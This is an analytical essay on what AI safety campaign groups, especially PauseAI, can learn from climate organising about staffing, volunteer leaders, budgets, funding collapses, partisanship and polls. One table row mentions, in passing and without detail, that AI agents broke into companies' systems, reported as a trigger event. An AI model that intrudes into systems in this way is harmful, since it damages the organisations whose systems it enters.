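Hahrie Han's *How Organizations Develop Activists* (2014) compares strong and weak local groups in two national American associations, one of doctors who campaigned on health care and one of environmentalists. Han gave both associations pseudonyms. Within each, she paired groups that worked in similar conditions but had very different records of getting people involved. She observed the groups, surveyed their members and ran field experiments.

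In some of the weaker groups, a few "lone wolves" did nearly everything. They became policy experts, attended hearings and sent comments to officials. Other weaker groups mobilised by offering many people quick tasks and letting them choose how much to take on, while a handful of leaders kept responsibility for planning. The strong groups combined mobilising with organising. They gave members work they had to do together, shared out real responsibility for it, coached them and discussed how things had gone.

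Pairing the groups helps rule out the possibility that the strong ones simply worked in friendlier places, but it can't rule out every alternative. A group may share out responsibility because it already has capable members, so the sharing may be partly a result of its strength. Three experiments that Han published in 2016 address some of this doubt. People were more likely to sign petitions, recruit others and attend meetings when the association approached them in a more personal way. But these experiments changed how the association made a request, which is much less than the months of coaching Han saw in the strong groups.

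If Han is right, a paid organiser should do less of the visible work. Suppose a local group needs a hall once a month. The organiser can spend an hour booking it each time, or spend five hours teaching a volunteer to find halls, arrange insurance and pass the job on to someone else. The teaching takes as long as five months of bookings, so it saves time only if the volunteer stays longer than that. A manager who counts events will push the organiser towards booking the hall. Counting the volunteers who ran something for the first time that month would be better.

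This also affects hiring. Han's strong groups depended on leaders who gave interesting work to others, so an excellent public speaker who likes to be at the front may be a poor organiser.

### The People's Climate Movement between marches

The organisers of the 2014 march kept their coalition going as the People's Climate Movement. It called a national day of action in October 2015 and held the Washington march in April 2017. In September 2018, days before a climate summit called by California's governor, it helped organise a San Francisco march that organisers estimated drew 30,000 people. The coalition suspended its work in 2020.

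The number of staff in a coalition like this rises and falls sharply. Many of the 40 to 50 people who worked full time on the 2014 march were on loan and went back to their own jobs afterwards. The coalition then needed only a few staff to keep its members in touch, but it had to borrow and train a new team for the next march. Borrowing staff means a coalition doesn't have to pay their salaries in the years between events, but it loses much of what they learned when they leave.

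The pandemic was probably a major reason for the suspension, since a coalition known for mass marches had little to do while people could not gather. Its members also lost relatively little by suspending it, because they had their own staff, supporters and bank accounts and could carry on their own campaigns. The suspension did not prevent a different coalition from organising another climate march in New York in September 2023. That coalition claimed a turnout of 75,000, which was smaller than even the lowest estimate for 2014.

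This is a reason for PauseAI and Pull the Plug not to set up a permanent joint office for occasional marches. It would be cheaper to keep good records of the last march, including the names of its stewards and the police officers who dealt with it, and to borrow staff again once the next march has a date.

### How Power Shift Network closed

Power Shift Network had a harder time because it employed its own staff year-round and much of its work led up to a single expensive event. It began in 2004 as the Energy Action Coalition, an alliance of seven or eight groups in the north-eastern United States that wanted to build a youth climate movement. Its main achievement was Power Shift, a conference that trained young campaigners. The first, in 2007, brought 7,000 students to Washington, and the 2011 conference brought more than 10,000. The coalition grew to more than 60 organisations and raised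 $5 million to $6 million a year from philanthropy.

In *Branching Narrative of Power Shift Network Organizational Sunsetting*, Ramirez, Franklin and colleagues (2024) describe how the network ended. The network recruited them as an outside team in April 2024, after its staff and board had fallen out. They interviewed people from both sides, as well as former directors and members.

For several years, the executive directors went on unpaid leave at least once a year because the network was short of money. In 2020, after the murder of George Floyd, funders made several three-year commitments to the network, which by then was led by people of colour. Much of the new money was for racial justice work. The network expanded its programmes but did not invest enough in training its staff or in the systems they needed.

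The network approved its budget for 2023 and went ahead with the next Power Shift. It could not recover the money it had committed to hotels and venues, some of it before the pandemic. Then it discovered that much of the funding from 2020 would not continue. Its longtime executive director left in October 2022, and the two colleagues who took over inherited a deficit they had no realistic way to close.

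About 700 people came to the conference in New Orleans in April 2023. Those who gave feedback were overwhelmingly positive, and one said they had "spent three days in the future". But enrolment was low, the organisers had dropped many of the planned activities, and the staff were on reduced hours. On Thursday 27 April the board told the staff they would all go on furlough from the following Monday.

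The staff answered with a collective letter, which they made public in June. The letter included the names and personal email addresses of two board members. Board members said the staff's public actions made it harder to raise the money that might have helped. In March 2024 the board announced that the network would close.

Ramirez and colleagues describe everyone involved as doing their best, and point to the pandemic, burnout, changing fashions among funders and a breakdown of trust. All this may be true, but their account also suggests a narrower cause. The network took on costs it could not cancel, and did so before it was sure of the income to cover them. The decision is understandable, since members had voted in 2019 to make these conferences the priority, and cancelling would have meant giving up the network's main purpose and losing the deposits. But it could have booked a smaller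 conference, or run the new programmes on contracts that ended when the grants did.

Volunteers can't lead an organisation if they don't see its accounts. They were supposed to be in charge of this network, since the bylaws gave the member organisations the power to direct it and the board consisted mainly of young people and former participants. But most of the college-age board members could serve only one term, the board had little contact with the members outside an annual meeting, and nobody told the members how much trouble the 2023 conference was in. Staff complained that they didn't know enough about the finances either.

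Fundraising was another weak point. The executive directors did almost all of it, which left them less time to train staff. The network planned to appoint a co-director for fundraising but only created two fundraising posts, and by then the deficit was too large. A fundraiser may take a year or more to bring in new donors, so a group should hire one while it still has enough money to last a year.

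The network also acted as a fiscal sponsor, receiving and managing money for small groups that had no legal status of their own. When a fiscal sponsor closes, the groups it sponsors have to find another or register themselves, even if their volunteers are doing well. An AI group that does this for its local branches should keep their money separate and agree in advance how to hand it back.

### 350.org's cuts and the affiliates that carried on

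350.org had more room to shrink. *Green group 350.org suspends US operations* (Colman, 2025) reports that 350.org's income for the 2025 and 2026 financial years had fallen by 25%. In *Time for Change*, Jellema (2025), the organisation's executive director, announced a cut of about 30% in its global staff and said it would campaign in fewer countries, but in more depth and for longer.

In a letter to other organisations, Jellema wrote that 350.org would "temporarily suspend programming" in the United States and elsewhere. It kept three American staff positions in the hope of reviving its operations later. In a more positive public post, she argued that cities and states now offered the best chance of progress in the United States, and said that a small team would support the independent local groups there. The two accounts are compatible, but a supporter who read only the post might not have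 realised how much 350.org was giving up in the country where it began.

Those local groups are affiliates, which share the 350 name but are legally and financially independent. According to 350 Network Council's *Our Story*, local people began setting them up in 2009. Many of the groups later raised money and hired staff, and the largest now have annual budgets of over $1 million. The strongest affiliates formed the council in 2018 to learn from each other and run joint campaigns. The council has its own national coordinator.

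Affiliates in Seattle, Minnesota, San Diego and Massachusetts carried on after 350.org's cuts. They had their own donors, and 350.org did not employ their staff, so its head office could not close them. If 350.org had employed all the local organisers, many would probably have lost their jobs in the same week.

The surviving affiliates employ staff too, so their survival doesn't show that volunteers outlast staff. They differed from 350.org's own American operation mainly in where their money came from. They are also the affiliates most likely to have a website and a press officer. A volunteer group that stopped meeting in January 2026 would probably not have announced it, so nobody can tell from the survivors how many small groups disappeared.

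The affiliates' strength may have contributed to 350.org's decision to leave. Jellema's letter lists the strength of other organisations in a country among the reasons for staying or leaving. 350.org could more easily leave a country where independent groups would continue the work, so it partly expected them to survive when it left.

A researcher could separate the effect of staff from that of independent money by listing every affiliate that existed in October 2025, recording which had employees, and checking two years later which were still meeting. Even then, groups with staff might last longer partly because successful groups find it easier to hire. Until someone does this, the affiliates are good evidence that local groups should have separate bank accounts, but they offer little guidance on how many people a group should employ.

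### How PauseAI went from volunteers to paid managers

In an early roadmap, PauseAI reported that it had about €90,000 in the bank and that nearly everyone worked unpaid. More than ten volunteers had written code for its website. The group planned to hire an organising director to help volunteers become more effective and improve how it took in newcomers, which is close to the job that Han's findings recommend. But the same person was also supposed to build alliances and raise funds, and Power Shift's directors had found that fundraising could be a full-time job.

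In September 2025 PauseAI announced a grant from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on the risks of AI, and advertised paid posts for a policy director, a community manager and the leads of its British and French chapters. PauseAI then had more than 600 members and chapters in 13 countries. Nine months later it still listed a policy director among the people it would hire with more money, so it had either never filled the post or lost the person it hired.

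In December 2025 PauseAI's paid executive team took over from the old leadership group of about twenty. The team reports to a board that includes the founder, Joep Meindertsma. Maxime Fournes became chief executive after two years of full-time unpaid work, most of it building the French chapter. PauseAI also hired organisers for several countries.

The new executive moved decisions from the Discord server into a shared database, under the rule that anything not written down doesn't exist. This may help volunteers as much as the new salaries do, because a new local group leader can look up what the previous one promised a councillor. It also helps the organisation prepare for losing staff.

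All this made PauseAI more expensive to run. Its spending since 2023 had averaged less than $200,000 a year, but in June 2026 it estimated that it needed $300,000 a year just to keep the executive team, continue operating and hold two conferences. Previously it could have survived a bad year by doing less, but now it also has salaries to pay.

The British chapter had to find its own money sooner. The global organisation had paid all its costs, about £100,000 a year, but could only continue to the end of June 2026. After that, each chapter was to be a separate legal body that raised its own funds. In a mid-year appeal, PauseAI UK said it had enough money for about three months at its lowest level of spending, and had raised around £13,000 in two months. That is £6,500 a month, which would cover most of its monthly costs of about £8,300, but people who respond to an emergency appeal may not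 give again the next month. The chapter also relied heavily on its director, Joseph Miller, who had limited time because he was studying for a doctorate at Oxford.

PauseAI France was further ahead, with paying members and its own payroll, and it had started ten local groups between December and June. PauseAI calls it the first chapter to support itself. Judging by 350.org's affiliates, this kind of independence could keep a chapter going if the global organisation runs out of money, provided the chapter also controls the websites and supporter lists it needs.

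### What happened after October 2026

PauseAI warned in June that its money would run out in October. When a reader asked how it was telling its volunteers, Fournes replied that it was being open with them but did not want to worry them more than the situation warranted. He added that a donation it had just heard about should keep it going for another two months. If the money looked likely to run out, he said, PauseAI would go back to being run by volunteers.

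Parts of PauseAI were active after October. Its French chapter, Pause IA, called a march through Paris on 14 November, from the American embassy to the Chinese one, to demand an international treaty (Boero, 2026, *Une marche pour arrêter la course l’IA va traverser Paris*). A week later, PauseAI UK held its November march in London. But PauseAI does not seem to have announced whether it raised the money it needed or how many employees it still had in December.

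The marches don't settle this, because national chapters can organise them without the global executive. The extra donation would also have funded the executive until about December, so its survival past the original October deadline would show little. If PauseAI is still hiring, training and publishing accounts in the spring of 2027, it will have found new money. If the chapters are active but the global team is not, PauseAI is probably using its fallback plan.

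Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, wrote on 25 November that grassroots groups had been "very underfunded" compared with the rest of AI safety. This is an insider's view, since Gates used to work full time in grassroots advocacy and most of the groups in the post wrote their own summaries. It is also a judgement about the whole field, so it doesn't show how much money PauseAI had.

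Gates also thinks that more money would help most if it came within weeks, and that a group short of money may become too cautious to act on a good opportunity. The September rush supports the point about speed, since an organiser hired in November would have missed it. Power Shift shows the opposite danger, of expanding on money that later stops. A cash reserve would reduce both risks. Six months of PauseAI's survival budget would be $150,000, enough to let it act quickly on an opportunity and give staff proper notice if funding fell.

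The September sign-ups could also provide steady income. To cover the British chapter's £100,000 a year, about 1,670 people would have to give £5 a month, or one in twelve if 20,000 signed up. One in a hundred may be more realistic for people who filled in a form during an alarming week. That would bring in £12,000 a year, enough to pay for a part-time administrator but not to replace large donors.

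### How many newcomers one paid organiser can take in

About 200 people a month were applying to volunteer with PauseAI in the middle of 2026. How many of them stay depends partly on whether anyone has time to talk to them. The following example uses invented but plausible figures, which a group could replace with its own:

- A full-time organiser works 150 hours a month and can spend half of them, 75 hours, on newcomers. The rest go on campaigns, meetings and paperwork.
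- Every applicant gets one hour, for a first conversation and some follow-up.
- One applicant in four becomes active and gets another five hours of coaching.

Each applicant then takes an average of 2.25 hours of an organiser's time (one hour plus a quarter of five hours). One organiser can take in about 33 applicants a month, so PauseAI would need six organisers to take in 200.

Suppose the organiser follows Han's advice and coaches volunteer leaders, who look after the newcomers. If each leader needs three hours of support a month, the organiser can support 25 of them. If each leader gives newcomers nine hours a month, they can take on four each, or 100 in total. Two paid organisers and 50 volunteer leaders could support all 200 applicants.

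The difficulty is finding and keeping 50 leaders. Two hundred applicants a month produce 50 active volunteers. If one in ten of those becomes a leader, PauseAI gains five leaders a month. If leaders stay for a year on average, it will eventually have about 60, which is enough. If they stay for six months, it will have only 30, and many applicants will wait weeks for a call. Persuading leaders to stay for a year instead of six months would double their number without more recruits.

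The example may overstate the benefits of the second method. Volunteer leaders will be less experienced than staff, and some will cancel at short notice. Some applicants also already have skills and need little help. But 100 is so far above 33 that the method would still be worthwhile if the volunteers were only half as effective.

Neither method could have handled the September rush with individual calls. One organiser making calls full time would need about eleven years to give 20,000 people an hour each, so the first welcome has to be a group event. Two hundred online calls of 100 people each would cover everyone, and experienced volunteers could host them from a script. The organisers could then concentrate on people who had offered to start something in their own town.

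### What PauseAI's three budgets would buy

PauseAI published three possible annual budgets in June 2026. The last two columns of the table show the worked example applied to the new regional organisers in each budget, on the assumption that they would spend half their time on newcomers. However, PauseAI may want them to spend more time starting chapters.

| Annual budget | What PauseAI would pay for | Extra newcomers a month, organisers alone | Extra newcomers a month, with volunteer leaders |
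|---|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | The existing executive team and two conferences | None | None |
| About $1 million | Two regional organisers; directors of operations, policy and fundraising; starting grants for chapters; work in Asia | About 67 | 200 |
| About $3.5 million | Five regional organisers; public affairs staff; a content team; a chief of staff; paid campaigns; much larger grants to chapters | About 167 | 500 |

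The smallest budget would keep PauseAI going without helping it take in more people. The group would have a paid executive but too few organisers to support the volunteers who are supposed to carry out its plans.

The middle budget looks like the best value for absorbing new people. Its two extra organisers could handle all the June applicants if they trained enough volunteer leaders. It also pays for a fundraising director, so that PauseAI would no longer risk closing if it lost one grant. Power Shift tried to fill the same gap in its fundraising too late. If only part of the $1 million arrived, the organisers and the fundraiser should probably be hired before the policy director, since PauseAI already leaves most detailed policy work to other groups.

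The largest budget adds $2.5 million, mostly for public affairs, publicity and grants, but only three more regional organisers. That budget would make sense if the September rush had permanently raised the number of people applying, or if a summit gave PauseAI a real chance to influence a treaty. It would be about 17 times PauseAI's average annual spending so far. Fournes has said he is more than 80% confident that ten times the resources would let PauseAI build a large and effective movement in under two years. But Sunrise hired quickly, and its managers and employees were soon absorbed in negotiations with each other. PauseAI has at least foreseen the problem, because the chief of staff's job would be to stop the organisation breaking as it grew.

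Grants to chapters may be the safest part of the largest budget, because a chapter that uses one to recruit its own paying members could survive later cuts at the central organisation, as the 350 affiliates did. If the grant pays an organiser's salary and the chapter recruits no donors, it will only delay the chapter's trouble by a year.

### Sharing out the work

A job probably needs a paid person if it carries legal responsibility, if it has to happen during working hours, or if a mistake would harm the rest of the group. Payroll and police negotiations are examples, though a retired accountant may run payroll very well as a volunteer, and an experienced steward may negotiate with the police just as well. Volunteers can lead most work that happens in one place and that a newcomer can learn by watching. For example, PauseAI UK asks its local groups to give a standard talk to different audiences,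 meet their MPs, and help people travel to protests.

The balance between paid staff and volunteers should also change over time. During the build-up, a group with one salary should spend it on an organiser. At the peak, it needs extra help for a few months and should hire most of that help on short contracts, even though these may put off some good candidates. As support falls, the remaining staff should protect the records and the money, and volunteers can keep the local groups meeting. The table applies this to an AI group with a few employees.

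| Phase | Jobs that usually need paid staff | Jobs volunteers can lead |
|---|---|---|
| Build-up: a few groups and little press | Training local leaders; keeping accounts; finding the first regular donors | Starting groups; giving the standard talk; meeting MPs; running the website if they have the skills |
| Peak: a rush of sign-ups and large protests | National press; permits and safety; supporter data; short-term contracts | Hosting group welcome calls; stewarding; arranging coaches; speaking to local papers |
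| Decline: fewer people and less income | Telling every group how long the money will last; paying what the group owes; storing contacts and records securely | Holding monthly meetings; keeping in touch with politicians; running one small local campaign |
| Rebuilding: new interest or a new opportunity | Raising money; contacting former leaders; updating the training | Mentoring newcomers; testing new campaigns; helping to choose the next national one |

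## Whether lessons from climate hold for AI

The argument for copying the climate movement rests on three premises:

1. Lawmakers who privately agree with campaigners will not act until they see a constituency, meaning a body of voters who care about the issue.
2. Campaigners can build that constituency in the time available.
3. Climate campaigns show how to build it.

An AI group needs all three. If lawmakers would act on good advice alone, for example, it should spend its money on briefings.

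### Whether lawmakers need to see a constituency

The best evidence from climate is an American bill that failed. In 2007 large environmental organisations and company heads launched the US Climate Action Partnership to design a cap-and-trade law, under which the government would cap total carbon emissions and companies would buy and sell permits to emit. The House of Representatives passed a version in June 2009, by 219 votes to 212. Senate rules meant the bill needed 60 of 100 votes there, and the Democratic leader gave up on it in July 2010.

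In *Naming the Problem*, the political scientist Theda Skocpol (2013) compared this with the campaign for President Obama's health care law, which passed in March 2010. Health reformers had built a national network of unions and community groups called Health Care for America Now. When the Democrats lost their sixtieth Senate seat that January, its local groups pressed their own representatives to pass the bill. Climate funders had probably spent more, but on policy experts, talks with business and advertising. One climate campaign spent about $50 million on advertisements during the Senate debate. Just before the House vote, only 24% of Americans told a pollster they understood what "cap and trade" meant. Opponents had a simpler message, that it would cost each family up to $3,100 a year.

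Skocpol also thinks the partnership put the environmental groups in a weak position. A company could bargain inside the partnership while its trade association lobbied against the result. The environmental groups had no alternative plan, so they kept making concessions. AI safety organisations that depend on the goodwill of AI companies could end up in the same position.

Her report started a long argument. Eric Pooley of the Environmental Defense Fund, which belonged to the partnership, replied in Grist's *Why the climate bill failed* that the partnership was the main reason the bill passed the House. He blamed its later defeat on poor execution, oil money and a president who had put health care first. Bill McKibben thought the inside route had been worth trying, but wrote in Grist's *Beyond baby steps* that senators could see the green lobbyists "lacked the ability to inflict pain or offer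 reward". The journalist Mark Hertsgaard, also in Grist, noted that everyone in the argument seemed to accept that a lack of public support was a big reason for the defeat.

David Roberts made the most damaging objection in his reply for Grist. The health care network steadied nervous Democrats who already wanted a bill, when they briefly had enough seats to pass one alone, but it won over no Republican senators. A climate bill would have needed votes from Republicans or coal-state Democrats, and winning those would have taken a far larger movement. Legal Planet's *The future of climate politics (Pt. 1)* (2013) shares his doubt that left-wing environmentalists could persuade hostile Republicans. Skocpol answered in Grist's *Learning from the cap and trade debate* that wavering Democrats were the right target. More than two dozen of them had voted in April 2009 to rule out passing a climate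 bill by simple majority, and she thought pressure from their own voters could change their minds.

The premise therefore holds best for politicians who already agree, and there is much less evidence about governments that oppose a pause. Saskia Bricmont, the member of the European Parliament who told PauseAI she needed more public support, already agrees, as does the congressman in Pittsburgh. But asking for public support can be a polite way of saying no, so PauseAI should find out what they do once the letters arrive.

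Governments have also acted without a mass constituency, as PauseAI accepts they did when they restricted human cloning. PauseAI argues that companies and states have far stronger reasons to keep building AI than they had to pursue cloning. That is plausible, so cap and trade is a better comparison than cloning because it threatened a rich industry.

### Whether there is time to build one

Climate campaigning has taken decades. Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, an essay from about 2023, dates the first World Climate Conference to 1979, the Kyoto Protocol to 1997 and the Paris Agreement to 2015. The United States passed its largest climate law in 2022, 43 years after that first conference. The essay advised AI campaigners to plan for a long campaign, on the assumption that the really serious risks were not close.

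Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'*. PauseAI said in June 2026 that it wanted to reach critical mass in two to three years. If it meets that goal, and Christiano's three years are the deadline, governments would have five to seventeen months to negotiate a treaty and start enforcing it.

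Movements can grow that fast. The American campaign to freeze nuclear weapons began in 1980, and about a million people rallied in New York in June 1982, but the campaign could draw on churches and older peace groups. The first treaty to abolish a whole class of nuclear missiles didn't come until December 1987, and historians disagree about how much the campaign contributed to it. In the climate movement, Sunrise grew from about 20 hubs to hundreds in a few months, and then lost most of them.

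In Pooley's account of 2009, climate campaigners thought the opportunity created by the 2008 election would not last. They had no time to build a grassroots movement, so they went ahead without one. A group that waits for a crisis or a friendly government before it starts organising will have the same problem. This supports PauseAI's plan to build early and recruit heavily when something happens, although in September 2026 it received more sign-ups than it could handle.

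A short deadline makes a slow campaign less valuable, but not worthless. A movement that became strong enough to win a treaty only in 2031 would be no help if AI took over in 2029. But Christiano called the risk high, not certain, and the movement could still matter if he is wrong. The premise probably holds for a large constituency but is much more doubtful for a working treaty.

### Whether climate campaigns succeeded

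The climate campaigns failed by 350.org's own measure. The group is named after its target of 350 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the air, but the level has passed 420 and is further from that target than ever. The world also emits more carbon dioxide than it did when 350.org began, and 2024 was the first full year more than 1.5°C warmer than pre-industrial times.

*Notes from the other existential risk*, a 2026 essay by a climate campaigner, says that scientists have dropped some of the worst scenarios for future warming, largely because of China's clean energy. China makes more than 80% of the world's solar panels and installs more renewable capacity than all other countries combined. Campaigners can claim part of the credit because they pushed for the subsidies that gave early solar manufacturers customers, but Western marches had little influence on Chinese industrial policy.

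AI safety groups can't count on the kind of help from technology that climate campaigns get. A coal company will switch to solar power if solar is cheaper, whatever its managers think about the climate. Second Thoughts doubts that safe AI will ever have that kind of price advantage over unsafe AI.

The climate record is also a poor guide to winning the treaty PauseAI wants. Under the Paris Agreement, countries choose their own targets and face no penalty for missing them. An AI treaty with those terms would let countries continue development without penalty. The campaigns are much better evidence on recruiting people, forming coalitions and delaying particular projects. This evidence is relevant to the third premise, that climate groups know how to build a constituency. They have built several, though they often failed to keep them.

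### Leicht's case against building a movement

Leicht makes the fullest opposing argument in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, which came out shortly before Yudkowsky and Soares's book in 2025. He challenges all three premises.

Leicht thinks lawmakers already respond to public feeling about AI, as long as it looks spontaneous. In July 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws. Leicht credits popular opposition channelled by the broadcaster Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn. If AI safety donors had paid to organise that opposition, he argues, supporters of the ban could have dismissed it as astroturf, a paid campaign posing as a grassroots one. A politician who hears from 5,000 people usually assumes that many others agree, but she may not if she knows that somebody recruited them.

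The Tea Party is a good counterexample. It had wealthy backers and its opponents called it astroturf, but Skocpol found that Republican politicians feared it because its members voted in primary elections. Leicht's warning applies more to mass emails, which take a minute to send, than to 50 people who turn up at a congressman's town hall.

Leicht's second objection is that campaigners would end up with the wrong constituency. Useful safety policies keep changing as the technology does, but movements hold on to their demands, and members may see a change as betrayal. A movement formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4 would now be asking for something unworkable. AI safety campaigners also cannot see the risk of extinction fall, whereas road safety campaigners can count deaths and move on from seat belts to speed limits. He expects members to drift towards inequality, the environment or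 general anger at technology companies. Politicians could then satisfy them with laws that do nothing about catastrophic risk.

PauseAI replies that a movement needs one clear demand, and that it would back a better one than a pause if it found one. It has already stopped referring to GPT-4 without any visible split, although changing a threshold is easier than changing a goal. It relies on its charter and its revocable licence to prevent drift. It also reports that people who joined the London march in February 2026 because of present-day harms came to support a pause during the discussion afterwards, but this is an organiser's account of one afternoon. Drift looks like Leicht's strongest point, given that half of PauseAI Australia's recruits care more about other issues and that Sunrise's members voted to widen its mission. PauseAI's defence against drift also gives volunteers less say.

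He also doubts that AI groups can copy the way radical and moderate environmentalists have helped each other. He accepts research suggesting that a radical group can make moderates look reasonable, but only if people can tell the two apart. Few people know the AI safety organisations well enough to do so, and several share donors, so one violent or foolish act could discredit them all.

PauseAI responds to the risk of violence with a rule of strict non-violence. Transformer adds that if warnings of catastrophe reliably radicalised people, one might expect attacks on oil executives, yet decades of climate warnings did not lead to them. It also argues that organising gives angry people an alternative to violence. The climate comparison is only partly reassuring, because the heads of AI companies are few and famous, and a person who expects extinction within two years may feel more desperate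 than one who fears floods in 2080.

On polarisation, PauseAI says it chooses language and allies that work across the political mainstream, and its Brussels conference had panellists from four political families.

Leicht would prefer many groups that each work on a single issue. His model is Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against sexual images of children. Such groups are harder to capture, and a scandal in one would do less damage to the rest. But artists who win a copyright law have little reason to campaign for a treaty on superintelligence. His plan would produce useful allies on particular bills, but leave hardly anyone pressing for the measure PauseAI thinks matters most.

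More than a year later, the public support he wanted to protect has grown. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put the share of Americans who want more regulation at 66% in October, up six points from December 2025. The marches and the petrol bomb attack on Sam Altman's home had not reversed that growth. It is harder to check whether politicians now trust that support less.

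### How climate became a partisan issue

In the United States, politicians divided over the environment before voters did. Skocpol used the scores that the League of Conservation Voters, a campaign group, gives members of Congress for their environmental votes. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican grew from 29 points out of 100 in 1990 to 63.5 in 2000 and 73.5 in 2010. Democratic and Republican voters differed by only 10 to 15 points from the mid-1990s to 2006 on whether the country spent too little on the environment.

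Republicans in Congress had several reasons to move first. Fossil fuel companies lobbied them, and anti-tax groups threatened to back challengers against anyone who compromised. Conservative think tanks supplied arguments that the science was uncertain. Skocpol cites a study of 141 books sceptical of environmental problems, published between 1972 and 2005, which linked 130 of them to such think tanks.

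Public opinion could still have turned out differently. The share of Americans who worried a great deal about global warming rose from 26% in 2004 to 41% in March 2007, after Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth*, and for a while Republicans grew more concerned too. Then Fox News began presenting climate science as a hoax and Gore, a former Democratic vice-president, as a hypocrite, and Republican voters became much more sceptical. Skocpol cites an analysis of quarterly data in which politicians' statements and votes affected public concern more than anything else the researchers tested, while extreme weather and scientific news had no significant effect. From 2009, Tea Party voters made it politically dangerous for Republicans to compromise.

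### What the polls say about AI

American voters are divided on AI, though less than Congress was on climate. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported a September poll of 2,140 adults in which 64% held that view. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported another September poll, on how serious the risks were.

| Poll | View | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Gap between the parties |
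|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigator Research | AI needs more regulation | 74% | 56% | 61% | 13 points |
| Labow | AI is developing too fast | 76% | Not given | 54% | 22 points |
| YouGov | The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 45% | 29% | 24 points |

These gaps are at least as large as the one among voters over environmental spending around 2000, though the questions are too different for a precise comparison. Most Republicans still want more regulation and think AI is moving too fast.

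Voters may be more divided over competition with China than over the danger of AI. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes a Politico poll in which 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. The same respondents were split on whether to slow down if that meant falling behind other countries, and Trump voters were especially keen to keep the lead. A treaty that also binds China is a good answer to the fear of falling behind, provided voters believe China would comply.

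Neither party has a clear lead with voters on AI yet. On 15 September, Rothschild's *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (2026) reported a small Republican advantage. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant Democratic advantage. In Labow's poll the parties were almost level, and 39% trusted neither. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) reported that most voters thought both the Trump administration and Congress were taking the risks too lightly.

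If AI becomes partisan in the way climate did, the split will appear in congressional votes years before it appears in polls. AI groups should therefore seek out Republican legislators and conservative local leaders now, while those politicians can still back a pause without losing a primary. They should also avoid relying on a celebrity from one party, as climate campaigners did with Gore. Senator Bernie Sanders, who met Yudkowsky and Soares in February 2026, is a valuable ally but could become that celebrity. Skocpol advised climate groups to build their support on the centre left, but she wrote after Republicans had united against climate action, and they have not united in that way on AI.

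### How the two problems differ

AI is easier than climate in that fewer people have to change. Billions of people burn fossil fuels, whereas a few companies build the most advanced AI, and perhaps a dozen countries matter. Treaty inspectors would have far fewer sites to check. This advantage could shrink. *Notes from the other existential risk* quotes researchers who warn that prevention becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows.

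AI campaigners also have more allies inside the industry. Many AI researchers say openly that their work could be dangerous, while for decades few people in the oil business said the same of theirs. Second Thoughts adds that AI safety would cost very little compared with rebuilding the world's energy supply. That may be true of safety research, but a pause would cost investors a lot of money, and they would probably fight it as hard as oil companies fought the carbon cap.

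The benefits of AI make restraint harder to argue for in one way and easier in another. The climate campaigner thinks restraint is harder to argue for with AI because nobody claimed that fossil fuels would cure cancer. But people depended on fossil fuels for heat and transport, and the carbon cap threatened to make both more expensive. A pause on training new models would let people keep the AI they already use, but they would lose future medicines and other advances. Those losses matter a great deal to a patient waiting for a treatment but are less visible than a higher electricity bill.

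On the other hand, a pause gives supporters no tangible benefit. If it works, the public will see only another year in which nothing terrible happened. Skocpol wanted the next climate law to send every household a yearly cheque from the proceeds of a carbon price, so that families would defend the law. Roberts doubted that voters would trust the government to send the money, and preferred to start with state energy programmes that already benefited people. AI campaigners have no obvious equivalent of either.

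Climate scientists can measure warming and agree on its main cause, while AI experts disagree widely about the chance of catastrophe. This disagreement makes it harder to reassure a cautious minister. It may matter less to the public than campaigners assume, because strong agreement among climate scientists did not stop Republican voters from turning sceptical in 2007. But it does help opponents of AI regulation, who can quote real disagreement without having to manufacture it.

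AI groups also have no equivalent of the Keystone XL pipeline to block, because a company that loses one data centre can train its model in another. Local AI groups therefore have fewer campaigns they can win, which makes it harder to keep volunteers.

Finally, the public worries most about jobs. In an Anthropic survey that the climate campaigner cites, 64% were concerned about job losses and 27% about AI escaping human control, the lowest figure on the list. The 63% in Politico's poll were answering a different question, since someone can think extinction is possible and still worry more about their wages. Concern about jobs gives campaigners a much larger audience, but it may lead those people to ask for retraining or redundancy pay instead of a pause. Campaigners may be able to combine the two concerns, because about eight in ten adults in Labow's poll wanted the government to prioritise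 both protecting workers and keeping AI under human control.

### Which lessons are about organising

Social Change Lab listed five ingredients of a successful movement in *Where is the AI safety movement?*, a June 2025 article in Waging Nonviolence, and found that AI safety fell short on most of them. Organisers control only some of the five, and several have changed since the article appeared.

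| Ingredient | AI in 2025, according to Social Change Lab | AI in December 2026 | What organisers can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grievances | Scattered; people liked AI more than they feared it | More Americans are anxious than hopeful | Connect people who have separate complaints |
| Trigger events | None yet | AI agents broke into companies' systems | Prepare, since they can't cause one |
| Leaders and narratives | No equivalent of Greta Thunberg | Still no single leader | Train many speakers and leaders |
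| Resources | Far less than the industry had | Still far less | Recruit regular donors |
| Political opportunities | Some pressure to regulate, but strong lobbying | Voters in both parties want regulation | Recognise an opening and use it quickly |

Training leaders and finding donors are plainly organising work, and so is preparing for a trigger, as PauseAI UK's experience in September 2026 showed.

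The climate campaigner's five lessons are mostly about topics other than organising. The first is that people came to see the 1.5°C target as a point of no return, so campaigners had to explain in 2024 that passing it did not mean they had lost. An AI group could make the same mistake by announcing a date or a model after which it will be too late. This lesson is about messaging, but it also affects organising, because volunteers may quit once that point passes.

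The second lesson is that climate groups wrongly treated adapting to warming as surrender, and the third is that they wrote off China too early. Both lessons are about policy and diplomacy, so they could help PauseAI draft its treaty but would not help a volunteer start a local group.

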